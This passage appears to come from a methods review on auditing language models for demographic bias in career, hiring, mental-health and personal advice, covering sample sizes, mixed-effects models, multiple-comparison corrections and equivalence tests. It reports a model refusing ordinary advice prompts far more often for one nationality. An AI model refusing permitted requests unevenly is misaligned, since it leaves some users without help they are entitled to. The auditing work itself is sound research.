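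Collecting more answers to each prompt helps more when chance is the larger component of the error. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that chance was typically larger. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was usually less than half the standard error due to chance. The same could be true of a bias audit, since one model answers two nearly identical prompts. A small pilot that collects several answers to each prompt would show which component is larger.

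The pilot also provides the figures for planning the main audit. Adapted from Miller's formula for comparing two models, the number of scenarios needed is:

S = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V(scenario) + V(chance) ÷ K) ÷ δ²

K is the number of answers per name in each scenario, and δ is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. In the example, V(scenario) is 13.44 million and V(chance) is 2 × 8,000², or 128 million. To detect a $1,200 gap with 50 answers per name, the auditor needs 88 scenarios and 8,800 answers. With five answers per name, the auditor needs 213 scenarios but only 2,130 answers. The better choice depends on whether scenarios or answers cost more.

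Detecting a gap of $600 instead of $1,200 takes four times as many scenarios, about 350 with 50 answers per name. The original 40 scenarios gave an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about $1,800 or more.

Some auditors try to avoid chance variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the model will run that way in practice. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it recommends company shares, and it recommends them in 60% of answers to Greg and 40% of answers to Emily. At temperature zero, it would always pick the more likely word, so it would recommend shares in every answer to Greg and none to Emily, and the measured gap would be 100 percentage points instead of 20.

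### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average gap and the variation between scenarios together. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used one in the Anthropic audit that produced DiscrimEval. They filled each of its 70 scenarios with 135 combinations of age, gender and race, which gave 9,450 prompts. They then calculated the log-odds that Claude 2 would say yes, which was always the better outcome for the person. In simplified form, their model is:

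log-odds of yes = average level + scenario's own level + average group effect + scenario's own group effect + error

The two averages are fixed effects. The scenario's own level and group effect are random effects, modeled as draws from a wider population of scenarios. The discrimination score is the average group effect relative to a 60-year-old white man, so a score of 0 means no average difference. A score of 1 would raise the probability of a yes from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

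Claude 2 tended to favor women, non-binary people and racial minorities, and to disfavor people over 60. Racial differences were smaller when race was signaled by names, but Tamkin and colleagues note that human raters identified only 58% of the Black names as Black. These results are mainly of historical interest, because Claude 2 is many generations old and its outputs were yes or no. The scenarios also had flaws that statistical modeling can't fix. Human raters checked examples from only 29 of the 70 scenarios, and Christian and Mazor left out five when they reused the set.

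The method still works for any numerical score, including a salary figure from a long answer. In the notation of lme4, a widely used statistics package, the model for the job-offer audit would be:

salary ~ name + (1 + name | scenario)

The "1" gives each scenario its own salary level, and "name" gives it its own gap. With only (1 | scenario), the auditor would assume that the gap is the same everywhere and get a standard error close to $253 again. (The code in Tamkin and colleagues' appendix lacks the vertical bar, so it does not specify random effects as printed.)

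*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a mixed-effects model and Miller's clustered errors agree when observations within every cluster are equally correlated. Clustered errors require fewer assumptions, while a mixed-effects model can account for both scenarios and names at once. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's analyses, however, the mixed-effects model could not separate differences between individual names from differences between races, because each name belonged to only one race. Its interval was five times as wide as the interval from a sample a quarter of the size, so they switched to a simpler regression with clustered errors.

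### Size, significance and many comparisons

Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so a large enough audit can detect a $20 difference that is too small to matter. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation is also a poor guide to its importance. In the example, a gap of $1,200 is 0.15 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small, but it is worth $1,200 a year to Emily if the employer agrees to whatever she asks for. The auditor should therefore report the gap in dollars, with its interval.

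An audit that compares five groups with a reference group on four outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If the tests are independent and the model treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. There are two common corrections:

- Bonferroni: divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, only p-values below 0.0025 count.
- Benjamini–Hochberg: sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

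Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01 for every test, so only the first result is significant. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Bonferroni is therefore better for accusing a particular product of bias, and Benjamini–Hochberg for finding problems to investigate.

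Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to their 36 planned comparisons. On a 5-point scale, the models rated the same job applications 0.047 points higher with Black names than with White names. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, excluded zero, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

Researchers can also start with a single test of all groups together. Christian and Mazor found their race and gender effects this way, by checking whether adding both attributes to a regression improved its predictions of a model's decisions. However, their regression treated 520 answers from 65 scenarios as independent and did not let the effect of race or gender vary by scenario, so it may have overstated the certainty of the result.

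No correction works if the auditor tries dozens of analyses and reports only the significant results. Preregistration, publishing the plan before collecting the data, guards against this. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the plan list every comparison covered by the correction. It suggests registering in stages when researchers refine their prompts during the study. A plan for the job-offer audit might name the salary gap between women and men as the main outcome and referrals, warmth and hedging as secondary outcomes.

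### Showing that a gap is small

An interval that includes zero does not show that a model treats two groups alike. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out about a similar problem, a small enough test cannot detect anything. To claim that two groups receive nearly the same advice, an auditor needs an equivalence test:

1. Set a margin: decide in advance how large a gap would be too small to matter, such as $1,000.
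2. Test both sides: check whether the data rule out a gap of $1,000 or more in Greg's favor, and then one of $1,000 or more in Emily's favor. With a 5% threshold for each, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

If the audit of 40 scenarios had found a gap of only $200, with the same standard error of $632, the 90% interval would have been −$866 to $1,266. The gap would not be statistically significant, but the auditor could not show that it was small either. With 400 scenarios and five answers per name, the interval would be −$315 to $715, and the auditor could claim equivalence.

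Whether an equivalence test passes depends on the margin as well as the data. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) reports a 90% interval of −0.3006 to 0.0506 against a margin of 0.3, so the test failed by 0.0006. The researchers had taken the margin from a plan that used different units, and they did not claim equivalence.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the racial gaps reported in *FairFund-Bench* as their margins, the gap sizes they tried to rule out. In hiring, they could rule out a rating gap as large as the published 0.090 points, but their first sample was too small to rule out the published ranking gap of 0.067 positions. They disclose that they decided after seeing this result to collect 12,000 more rankings of individual candidates, which let them rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions for Black applicants. For rankings in lending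 and medical triage, the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of the published size remains possible there. Using an earlier study's result as the margin is also questionable, since a smaller gap could still harm applicants.

### Refusals and unusable answers

Some answers contain no salary figure because the model refuses, gives only general tips or produces garbled text. Dropping these answers from the analysis can hide a difference between groups. Suppose Greg gets a figure in all of his 100 answers and Emily in only 80 of her 100, and both sets of figures average $95,000. Comparing only the averages would show no gap, even though Emily is 20 percentage points less likely to get a figure.

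In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental-health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. Many audits delete refusals before scoring, but including them did not solve the problem, because most of the scoring methods treated a polite refusal as unbiased. By one word-list measure, answers about North Koreans were 2.16 times as biased as answers about Americans without the refusals and 1.95 times with them, so including the refusals made the model's treatment of North Koreans look better even though it refused prompts about them more often.

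Even counting refusals requires care. In a second set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 1.76 times as often for North Koreans. The researchers' initial search for "I can't" gave a ratio of 1.15 because it didn't recognize curly apostrophes and missed 20 refusals.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in completed answers, with a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer. Whether a refusal helps or harms a group depends on the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines requests for harmful content about different groups, where a refusal protects the group, but a user who is refused salary advice is left without help.

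Auditors often resend a prompt when a program cannot read the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed one retry, after which only 0.4% of answers were still unusable. For long advice, the auditor should also keep the first attempt, because it is what a user would have seen. If one group has more missing salary figures, the auditor can fill them in with the lowest plausible salary and then with the highest. If 5% of Emily's figures are missing and plausible salaries range from $85,000 to $100,000, the choice changes her average by at most $750, too little to reverse a gap of $1,200.

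## What audits of hiring and career advice have found

Few audits have scored long career advice. Most ask a model for a salary figure or a choice between two candidates, because these answers are easy to count. The most direct evidence on advice comes from Born and colleagues, who collected both free text and short answers.

### Negotiation advice for women and men

Born and colleagues began with 6,000 open-ended requests. They based the wording on messages that mid-level and senior professionals had sent to an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. In each request, the user stated a gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, a computer systems manager or a management consultant. The combinations of these details made 12 experimental conditions. The prompts gave little other information, so the model had to fill in the rest.

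The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average (95% interval: $2,097 to $2,720). The interval is narrow because there were thousands of answers, but those answers provide only six matched comparisons. If each comparison were equally likely to favor men or women, all six would favor the same sex about 3% of the time. This is fairly convincing evidence that the recommendations favor men for jobs like these, but the gap could be quite different for nurses or salespeople.

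Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare, 69% of those of parental leave and 68% of those of mental-health and wellness programs. Answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement, 64% of those of severance packages and 61% of those of company shares. These are shares of mentions, so the childcare figure does not mean that 80% of women received advice about childcare. If the model raised childcare with 4% of women and 1% of men, women would account for 80% of the mentions.

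The second study was a preregistered test with 80,000 requests, 20,000 for each of four models. This time first names and pronouns signaled gender. The models recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 employment terms drawn from the first study. All four recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. The average gap was $5,820, or about $2,500 without Claude. Born and colleagues therefore emphasize the direction of the gap and the result for each model, not the average.

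The models also gave men wider salary ranges. Claude's spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues take this to mean the models encouraged men to consider a broader set of outcomes. But if a model sets its range as a percentage of the salary, a higher salary produces a wider range.

In the rankings, the odds of a higher position for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as great for women as for men. The odds ratio was 2.26 for parental leave and 1.61 for flexible hours. Company shares (0.61), relocation assistance (0.63) and salary increases (0.75) ranked higher for men. Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, but these differences are not independent, because moving one term up a list pushes others down. Only wellness programs showed no significant difference, although a similar item had gone mostly to women in the free-text answers.

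To check whether these differences followed traditional gender roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). The ratings had a correlation of −0.71 (95% interval −0.86 to −0.45) with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. In other words, the more closely people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritize it for women. The same relationship appeared in all four models, so the differences are unlikely to be arbitrary.

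The two studies support different conclusions. The evidence from four models consists of salary figures and rankings of a fixed list, not free text. The evidence that long answers steer women and men toward different terms comes from the first study, in which users stated their gender outright. Audits with several types of cue have shown that a name might not have the same effect. The second study used only typically White names, so it cannot show whether someone named Lakisha would receive the same advice as someone named Emily.

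Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination, even if the models accurately predict what women and men usually want. They also cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people saw the long-term cost in pay. An answer that recommends flexible hours to Emily without mentioning this cost may therefore encourage a choice she would not make if she knew about it.

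### Why a knowledge test can miss bias in salary advice

The task strongly affects how much bias an audit finds. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko et al., 2025) compared three tasks on four models that are several generations old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the first task, they told each model that it belonged to a group ("You are a female") and gave it multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. They compared its accuracy as a man and a woman, as members of four ethnic groups, and as an expatriate, a migrant and a refugee. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were statistically significant. A 5% threshold would normally produce about 36 false alarms, so this test was unusually unlikely to flag a difference. It could easily have missed a small effect, because each subject had only 100 questions and the models gave nearly the same answers in every role.

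In the second task, the user stated their sex and asked whether their answer to a question was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. Accepting a wrong answer leaves a woman believing something false, though it may look like favorable treatment.

In the third task, the user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migration status and asked what starting salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The models answered each version 30 times, giving only a dollar figure. This time 111 of 400 comparisons (28%) were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often suggested lower salaries to women, refugees, and Black and Hispanic users. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women, so the 28% does not measure gender bias.

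Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the characteristics that had led to the highest and lowest average salaries. The male Asian expatriate profile received significantly higher salary recommendations than the female Hispanic refugee profile in 35 of 40 tests. Because they chose these profiles for their extreme results, the tests show how far the effects can add up but don't measure how often ordinary users receive different figures.

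The tasks' results differ partly because of how they were measured. A salary can move by any amount, and 30 repeated answers can reveal a small shift, while an answer to a test question is either right or wrong. The first task also assigned the demographic group to the model, while the third assigned it to the user. Even with these differences, a model can pass a knowledge test in every demographic role and still advise a user named Emily to ask for a lower salary than a user named Greg.

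### Advice about candidates

AI advice on which of two candidates to interview should depend only on their qualifications, but this is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Castleman, Shen and colleagues solved this problem by constructing pairs of resumes with a known difference in qualifications.

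In one hiring audit, researchers had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each job advertisement. They made a weaker version by removing required qualifications and a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. Criterion validity is the share of pairs with unequal qualifications in which a model picks the stronger candidate. To make pairs with equal qualifications, the researchers reworded the same résumé and added different signs of race and gender. Discriminant validity is the share of these equal pairs in which the model declines to choose.

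When two résumés differed by only one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 87% of pairs written by one model and 93% of those written by another. GPT-5 did so in 83% and 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% and 50%. For most models, nearly all the errors were failures to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate.

An auditor needs both scores, because a model that never chose anyone would have perfect discriminant validity. In tests on software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96% of equal pairs but identified the stronger candidate in only 72% of unequal ones, so its apparent fairness partly reflects a tendency not to choose.

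Race and gender mattered mainly when candidates were equally qualified. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated candidates from different groups at similar rates. In equal pairs where the résumé stated the person's group, for example through an award from a professional association, the models chose White men in 14% of cases and members of the other groups in 24% on average. White men were also chosen least often when the models had to choose, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. If many applicants are about equally qualified, a preference that affects only ties could still decide who gets many of the interviews.

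In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) found a similar preference for women among 20 models. He had them choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and repeated every choice with the genders swapped. The models chose women 56.4% of the time. When the outcome was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose men only 51.3% of the time, though a general preference for women should have affected both kinds of choice about equally. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as gender. The models chose the first person listed for a benefit 57.2% of the time.

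### When many models reject the same people

A biased employer does less damage if applicants can apply elsewhere. Kline and colleagues' audit of large American companies found that discrimination varied widely between them. If employers all rely on similar models, an applicant rejected by one employer may be rejected by the others too.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models from different developers. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers gave one applicant's profile a name signaling race and gender, and a graduation date signaling an age under 35 or over 45. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other applicant.

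They ran the test on both the base version of every model, which has learned only to predict text, and the finished version, which post-training has taught to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate would have been about 1% if ten models had decided by independent coin flips, and about 50% if they had always agreed.

The models agreed more after post-training partly because they got better at recognizing the stronger applicant. Measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in a model's choices, up from 9.3% before post-training. Race, gender and age explained only 1.6%, almost the same as before, so most of the extra agreement did not come from demographic bias.

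But after post-training, the models excluded older applicants more often than younger ones (20.1% versus 14.5%). The bias against older applicants grew in eight of the ten models. By contrast, most models tended to favor Black and female applicants. Part of the apparent age bias may arise because moving a graduation date back by 20 years without adding experience could make a career look slow or interrupted.

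These figures describe ten models comparing one applicant with one rival. A real applicant faces different rivals at each company, so they might succeed elsewhere even if every company used the same model. For someone seeking advice, the equivalent risk is that a second opinion repeats the first. All four of Born and colleagues' models gave women lower salary targets, so Emily could not have avoided the gap by switching between them, although its size would have changed.

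### Summaries and reference letters

A hiring manager might ask an LLM for text rather than a decision, such as a summary of an application or a draft of a reference letter. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, compared decisions and summaries on the same material. They worked with the Dutch employment and social security agency and adapted DiscrimEval's 70 scenarios, which they also translated into Dutch. Only two were about job offers, and the others covered matters such as loans, visas and housing.

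When asked to make yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, gender and background were stated, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to favor women, younger people and African Americans. Excluding requests with a nearly certain outcome, the largest gender gap was 10.6 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 in Dutch. When the prompts gave only names instead, the effect of gender was usually too small to detect.

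Huijzer and Chen had the models summarize each request, removed the words that revealed the person's group, and asked for a decision based on the summary. If the models had left out more of women's strengths, for example, the decisions should have become less favorable to them. The decisions barely differed between groups. The only significant effect was an advantage for 25-year-olds in English summaries by GPT-3.5, which could be a false alarm given the number of comparisons. The summaries' length, sentiment and word overlap also barely differed.

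This result is reassuring about summaries but not about advice, because a summary has to follow a source text, and each source contained balanced arguments for and against the request. When Emily asks what to negotiate for, no source text determines whether the answer should include childcare or company shares.

A model writing a reference letter receives some facts about a person but chooses how to present them. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, studied letters written by an early version of ChatGPT and by Alpaca, a small research model. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each, and collected more than 10,000 letters.

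A classifier sorted sentences in the AI-written letters into agentic ones, which present the person as a leader or a high achiever, and communal ones, which present them as kind or cooperative. Letters for men contained a significantly larger share of agentic sentences. In one pair based on the same biography, the woman was "great to work with" and the man "a standout in the industry". Earlier research on letters written by people found the same pattern, and also that readers consider agentic language a better sign of someone worth hiring.

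Wan and colleagues also found bias in details that the models invented. In sentences that the biography did not support, the language about women was even less agentic than in the letters as a whole. This suggests that the models relied more on stereotypes where they had fewer facts.

These findings are now mainly historical because the models are more than three years old. The published test statistics indicate that the difference was unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure its size. The classifier was trained on examples written by ChatGPT, so it may share some of ChatGPT's associations between gender and style. Still, the study showed that two letters can both recommend a candidate while giving an employer different reasons to hire her, a problem that later audits of short answers cannot measure.

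### Favoring women as candidates but recommending lower pay

These results seem to conflict. Several audits found that models prefer women as candidates, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps in interview decisions that generally favored women. Yet models tell women to ask for less money than men. The choice of models does not seem to explain the conflict, because Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found both patterns in mostly the same models.

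Researchers asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to act as hiring managers and showed them 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. In separate requests, the models rated the candidate's qualifications, decided whether to hire them and set their pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women and usually rated them as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined. Because the requests were separate, a model could not have lowered its pay offers to offset its greater willingness to hire women.

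A model might recommend higher pay for a woman when an employer asks about her than when she asks for herself. Geiger and colleagues tested both roles. When the new employee was asking, all four versions of ChatGPT recommended about $800 to $1,300 more for "he/him" than for "she/her". When the employer was asking, two versions favored men slightly and two favored women slightly, and none of these differences met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. However, the gender cue was also more prominent in the employee's request, because the employee announced their pronouns while the employer simply used them. Role cannot explain Gerszberg and colleagues' results, because their models offered women less while acting as the employer.

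A second possibility is that models copy real pay gaps from their training text. They would then base salary figures for women on what women earn, but the pay gaps would not affect their answers about whether to hire someone. This explanation fits Gerszberg and colleagues' results well, but it predicts lower figures for women regardless of who asks, which Geiger and colleagues did not find.

Models might also lower the figure to protect women from a penalty for bargaining hard. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they don't. A model that had learned this might advise Emily to request less, but it would have no reason to advise her employer to offer less. This explanation fits the ChatGPT results but not the lower offers in Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment.

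Models may also prefer female candidates because their training not to discriminate against women and minorities goes too far in hiring decisions, while leaving salary advice unchanged. Castleman and colleagues, Huijzer and Chen, and Gerszberg and colleagues all suggest some form of overcorrection. Bone and colleagues provide the best test because they compared models before and after post-training. Post-training raised the preference for women by only 1.1 percentage points, or 0.5 points excluding one unusual model. Overcorrection therefore looks like a minor cause in these ten open models, though it could matter more in commercial ones.

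Finally, evidence is mixed on whether the preference for women comes from comparing candidates side by side. Rozado cites an earlier study of his in which models favored women in direct comparisons but rated men and women almost equally when they saw one résumé at a time. But the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested assessed candidates individually and still favored women. The preference also persisted when Castleman and colleagues allowed models to decline to choose.

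None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and more than one may be correct. The evidence does show that how often a model recommends hiring women is a poor guide to the salaries it recommends for them. An employer that checks only selection rates for bias could therefore miss that a model sets women's pay too low.

To separate the explanations, an auditor could put several versions of the $85,000 job offer to the same models:

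| Change to the request | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| The employer asks what to offer Emily or Greg | If the gap disappears, the person's role or the expected penalty could explain it |
| The user asks only what the job usually pays | If women still get a lower figure, the model is probably copying pay gaps |
| The user says that the employer expects everyone to negotiate | If the gap shrinks, the model was probably allowing for a penalty |
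| The manager asks about one candidate, then about two side by side | If women do better only side by side, the comparison creates the preference |
| The base and finished versions of a model choose between candidates | If only the finished version favors women, post-training is the likely cause |

The auditor would have to test whether the gap changes between versions, not just whether it is significant in one and not in another. If the gaps in two versions vary independently, detecting a $1,200 change takes about twice as many scenarios as detecting a single gap of $1,200. With the figures from the earlier salary example and five answers per name, the auditor would need about 426 scenarios instead of 213.

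Free-text answers could provide further evidence. If they often warn Emily, but not Greg, that the employer may react badly to a high request, this would support the idea that the model's advice reflects an expected penalty. Their absence would not rule the idea out, since a model's answers do not always reveal what influenced them. None of these audits combined long answers with both sides of the negotiation.

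## What audits of mental-health and personal advice have found

Auditors of mental-health advice first have to decide what good support consists of and then score responses on it, because a message about grief doesn't call for a number, such as a salary, that they could compare directly.

### How auditors score support

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) combined two scales that therapists and psychologists already used. One, EPITOME, rates three elements of empathy from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The other runs from 1 to 5 and comes from motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

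| Element | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |
| Encouragement of change | Dwells only on the person's problems | Builds on their strengths, hopes and past successes |

Neither scale covers safety or referral. Auditors score these separately by checking whether an answer recognizes signs of suicide risk and whether it names somewhere to get help, such as a crisis line.

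Two answers can be equally warm while one gives more useful advice. Suppose Emily and Greg each send the earlier message about a mother who died three months ago. Both answers express sorrow, describe how exhausting four hours of sleep must be and ask whether the user feels alone. Only Greg's answer tells him to book one of his six free counseling sessions this week. The two answers get the same empathy score, but Greg's is more likely to get him help. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026) rates cognitive support and emotional resonance separately and reports a gap between them across nine models, which a single average would hide.

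### Two tests of GPT-4

Gabriel and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They first asked two clinical psychologists to rate 28 answers from GPT-4 and 22 from Reddit users, without revealing which was which. Both psychologists rated GPT-4 higher for emotional reaction (0.86 and 1.11, compared with 0.23 and 0.50 for Reddit users) and for encouraging change (3.08 and 3.13, compared with 2.08 and 2.31). They report that GPT-4 was 48% better at encouraging change, which matches the first psychologist's ratings, but the second psychologist's ratings give about 35%. The psychologists agreed only modestly on empathy (kappa of 0.25 to 0.42).

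The researchers then ran two tests for bias, which produced different results. In the first, they took 11 Reddit posts that gave GPT-4 no clue about the author and edited them to signal a Black or White man or woman. Some edits stated the identity ("I am a 32yo Black woman") and others hinted at it, such as by mentioning natural hair. GPT-4's overall empathy ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55. It averaged 0.50 across the four Black versions and 0.51 across the four White versions. Empathy varied more in replies from paid human volunteers.

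In the second test, GPT-4 answered 878 real posts, which the researchers had grouped by the race GPT-4 inferred for each author. Answers to Black posters scored lower than those to posters of unknown race in almost every combination of model and prompt. The paper's abstract gives the gap as 2% to 13%. Its introduction gives 2% to 15% for Black posters and 5% to 17% for Asian posters, perhaps because those ranges also include comparisons with White posters. If the percentages refer to overall empathy, which averaged about 0.5 in the first test, a 13% gap is less than 0.07 points on a two-point scale.

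Only the first test is a controlled comparison. In the second, the posts differed in much more than the author's race. Some came from communities such as r/BlackMentalHealth, and a post about racism at work may get a different reply than one about panic attacks, regardless of who wrote it. Human replies on Reddit showed a similar gap, scoring 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for White posters. People and GPT-4 might share a bias, or the content of the Black posters' posts might lead to less warm replies. The White group also had only 47 posts. The controlled test avoids these problems, but it used only 11 posts, which is too few to rule out a small bias.

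Both tests also relied on automatic classifiers that mostly measured warmth. On the unedited posts, GPT-4 scored 1.39 for emotional reaction, 0.12 for exploration and, judging by its average of 0.53 over the three elements, only about 0.08 for interpretation. The psychologists had given it 0.75 and 0.93 for interpretation on other posts. A model could therefore have interpreted one group's problems much less accurately than another's without the classifiers detecting it.

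### Personas and stated identities

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tested more groups. They combined eight cultural regions, four genders and six age ranges, each of which they could also leave out, to make 315 personas. Four models, now several generations old, responded to 300 accounts of emotional experiences as if each persona had written them. For each attribute, the researchers calculated:

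shift = empathy score with the attribute − empathy score without it

They did this first with the attribute as the only detail about the user, and then as part of a fuller persona. Stating only a culture changed Llama 3's emotional reaction score by an average of 0.25, but the change was only 0.03 when the persona could also include an age and gender. Much of the 0.25 change may therefore reflect the effect of adding any personal detail. Gender had a larger effect that mostly remained in the fuller persona, with shifts from −0.61 to 0.13 when it was stated alone and from −0.51 to 0.18 when it was combined with other details.

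All four models gave their least empathetic responses to personas from Confucian cultures, and Llama 3's answers to them were especially likely to include the words "filial" and "piety". But the researchers had asked for responses tailored to the persona, so the results don't show how the models treat a user who happens to mention a background.

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", before 1,307 social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. They compared nine marginalized identities with four majority ones, and also tested "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" to see the effect of adding any personal detail at all.

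The safety of answers to suicidal posts depended much more on the model than on the user's stated identity. Each of the six models recognized the risk and offered crisis resources at rates that differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized and majority users. But Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in only about 50% of its answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 96% to 98%.

The explanations in the answers did change. One answer to a user worried about rent mentioned "financial worries" when the user said they were White, but "your immigration status" when the same user said they were an immigrant. The post had never connected immigration status to the distress. In one of the two sets of posts, Gemini attributed distress to identity in 8.7% of answers to marginalized users (34% for immigrants) and 0.3% of answers to majority users. The rate never exceeded 1.4% when users said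 they were students or teachers, so a reaction to personal details in general cannot explain the gap.

A language model scored these attributions. One researcher checked 50 of its labels, confirming 24 of 25 flagged attributions and finding none in 25 unflagged answers. A sample that small can only rule out missed attributions in more than about 11% of unflagged answers, and most of the attribution rates were below 11%. The true rates could therefore be noticeably higher, but missed attributions would explain the gap between groups only if the scoring model missed those to majority identities especially often.

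Mentioning a user's identity can also be good care, since discrimination contributes to distress. Between 15% and 28% of answers to LGBTQ+ users named a specialized service, such as the Trevor Project, a crisis line for young LGBTQ+ people. Answers to immigrants were the most likely to attribute the user's distress to their identity, but fewer than 3% of them named a service for immigrants. Goel and colleagues cite clinical guidance that recommends asking people how they understand their difficulties. By that standard, asking "Has being an immigrant made this harder?" is better than ignoring the disclosure or assuming the answer.

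Instructions developed with a clinician reduced attribution to below 1% and raised the rate at which models provided crisis resources to between 93% and 100%. They also made the models engage less with identity in general, so some useful tailoring may have disappeared.

### Blame in personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots whether they have behaved badly. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, built from 1,298 conflicts in which the user describes their own misconduct. In one, a user who keeps bees with a partner spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Ten models answered each message once with "I am a man" at the start and once with "I am a woman". The table shows the average difference between answers to men and to women.

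| Measure | Conflicts with a partner | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full blame for the user | +23 points | +6 points |
| Share of the answer that corrects or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
| Share of the answer that shows empathy for the user | −9 points | −4 points |
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

All ten models blamed men more in both settings. The choice of judge does not seem to explain this gap. When Si and colleagues replaced the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.4, the gap kept the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs without knowing the user's gender agreed with the judge 76% to 83% of the time.

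In the partner conflicts, changing the user from a woman to a man also changed the partner from a man to a woman, so the difference in blame could come from models being harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. In the public conflicts only the user's gender changed, so the 6-point gap is a better estimate of how the user's own gender affects blame.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) separates the effect of the user's gender from that of the other person's by rewriting 11,270 real Reddit disputes in all four gender combinations. A newsletter article, *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026), summarizes the results for four models. If the user was a woman, the odds that a model blamed her were 9% to 52% lower. If the other person was a woman, the odds that it blamed the user were 2.7 to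 9.2 times as high. For a dispute in which a model would blame the user 20% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises that to 40%. Most verdicts were more clear-cut than this, and gender changed only a minority of them. The other person's gender had the larger effect, which suggests that protectiveness toward women accounts for much of the gap in partner conflicts.

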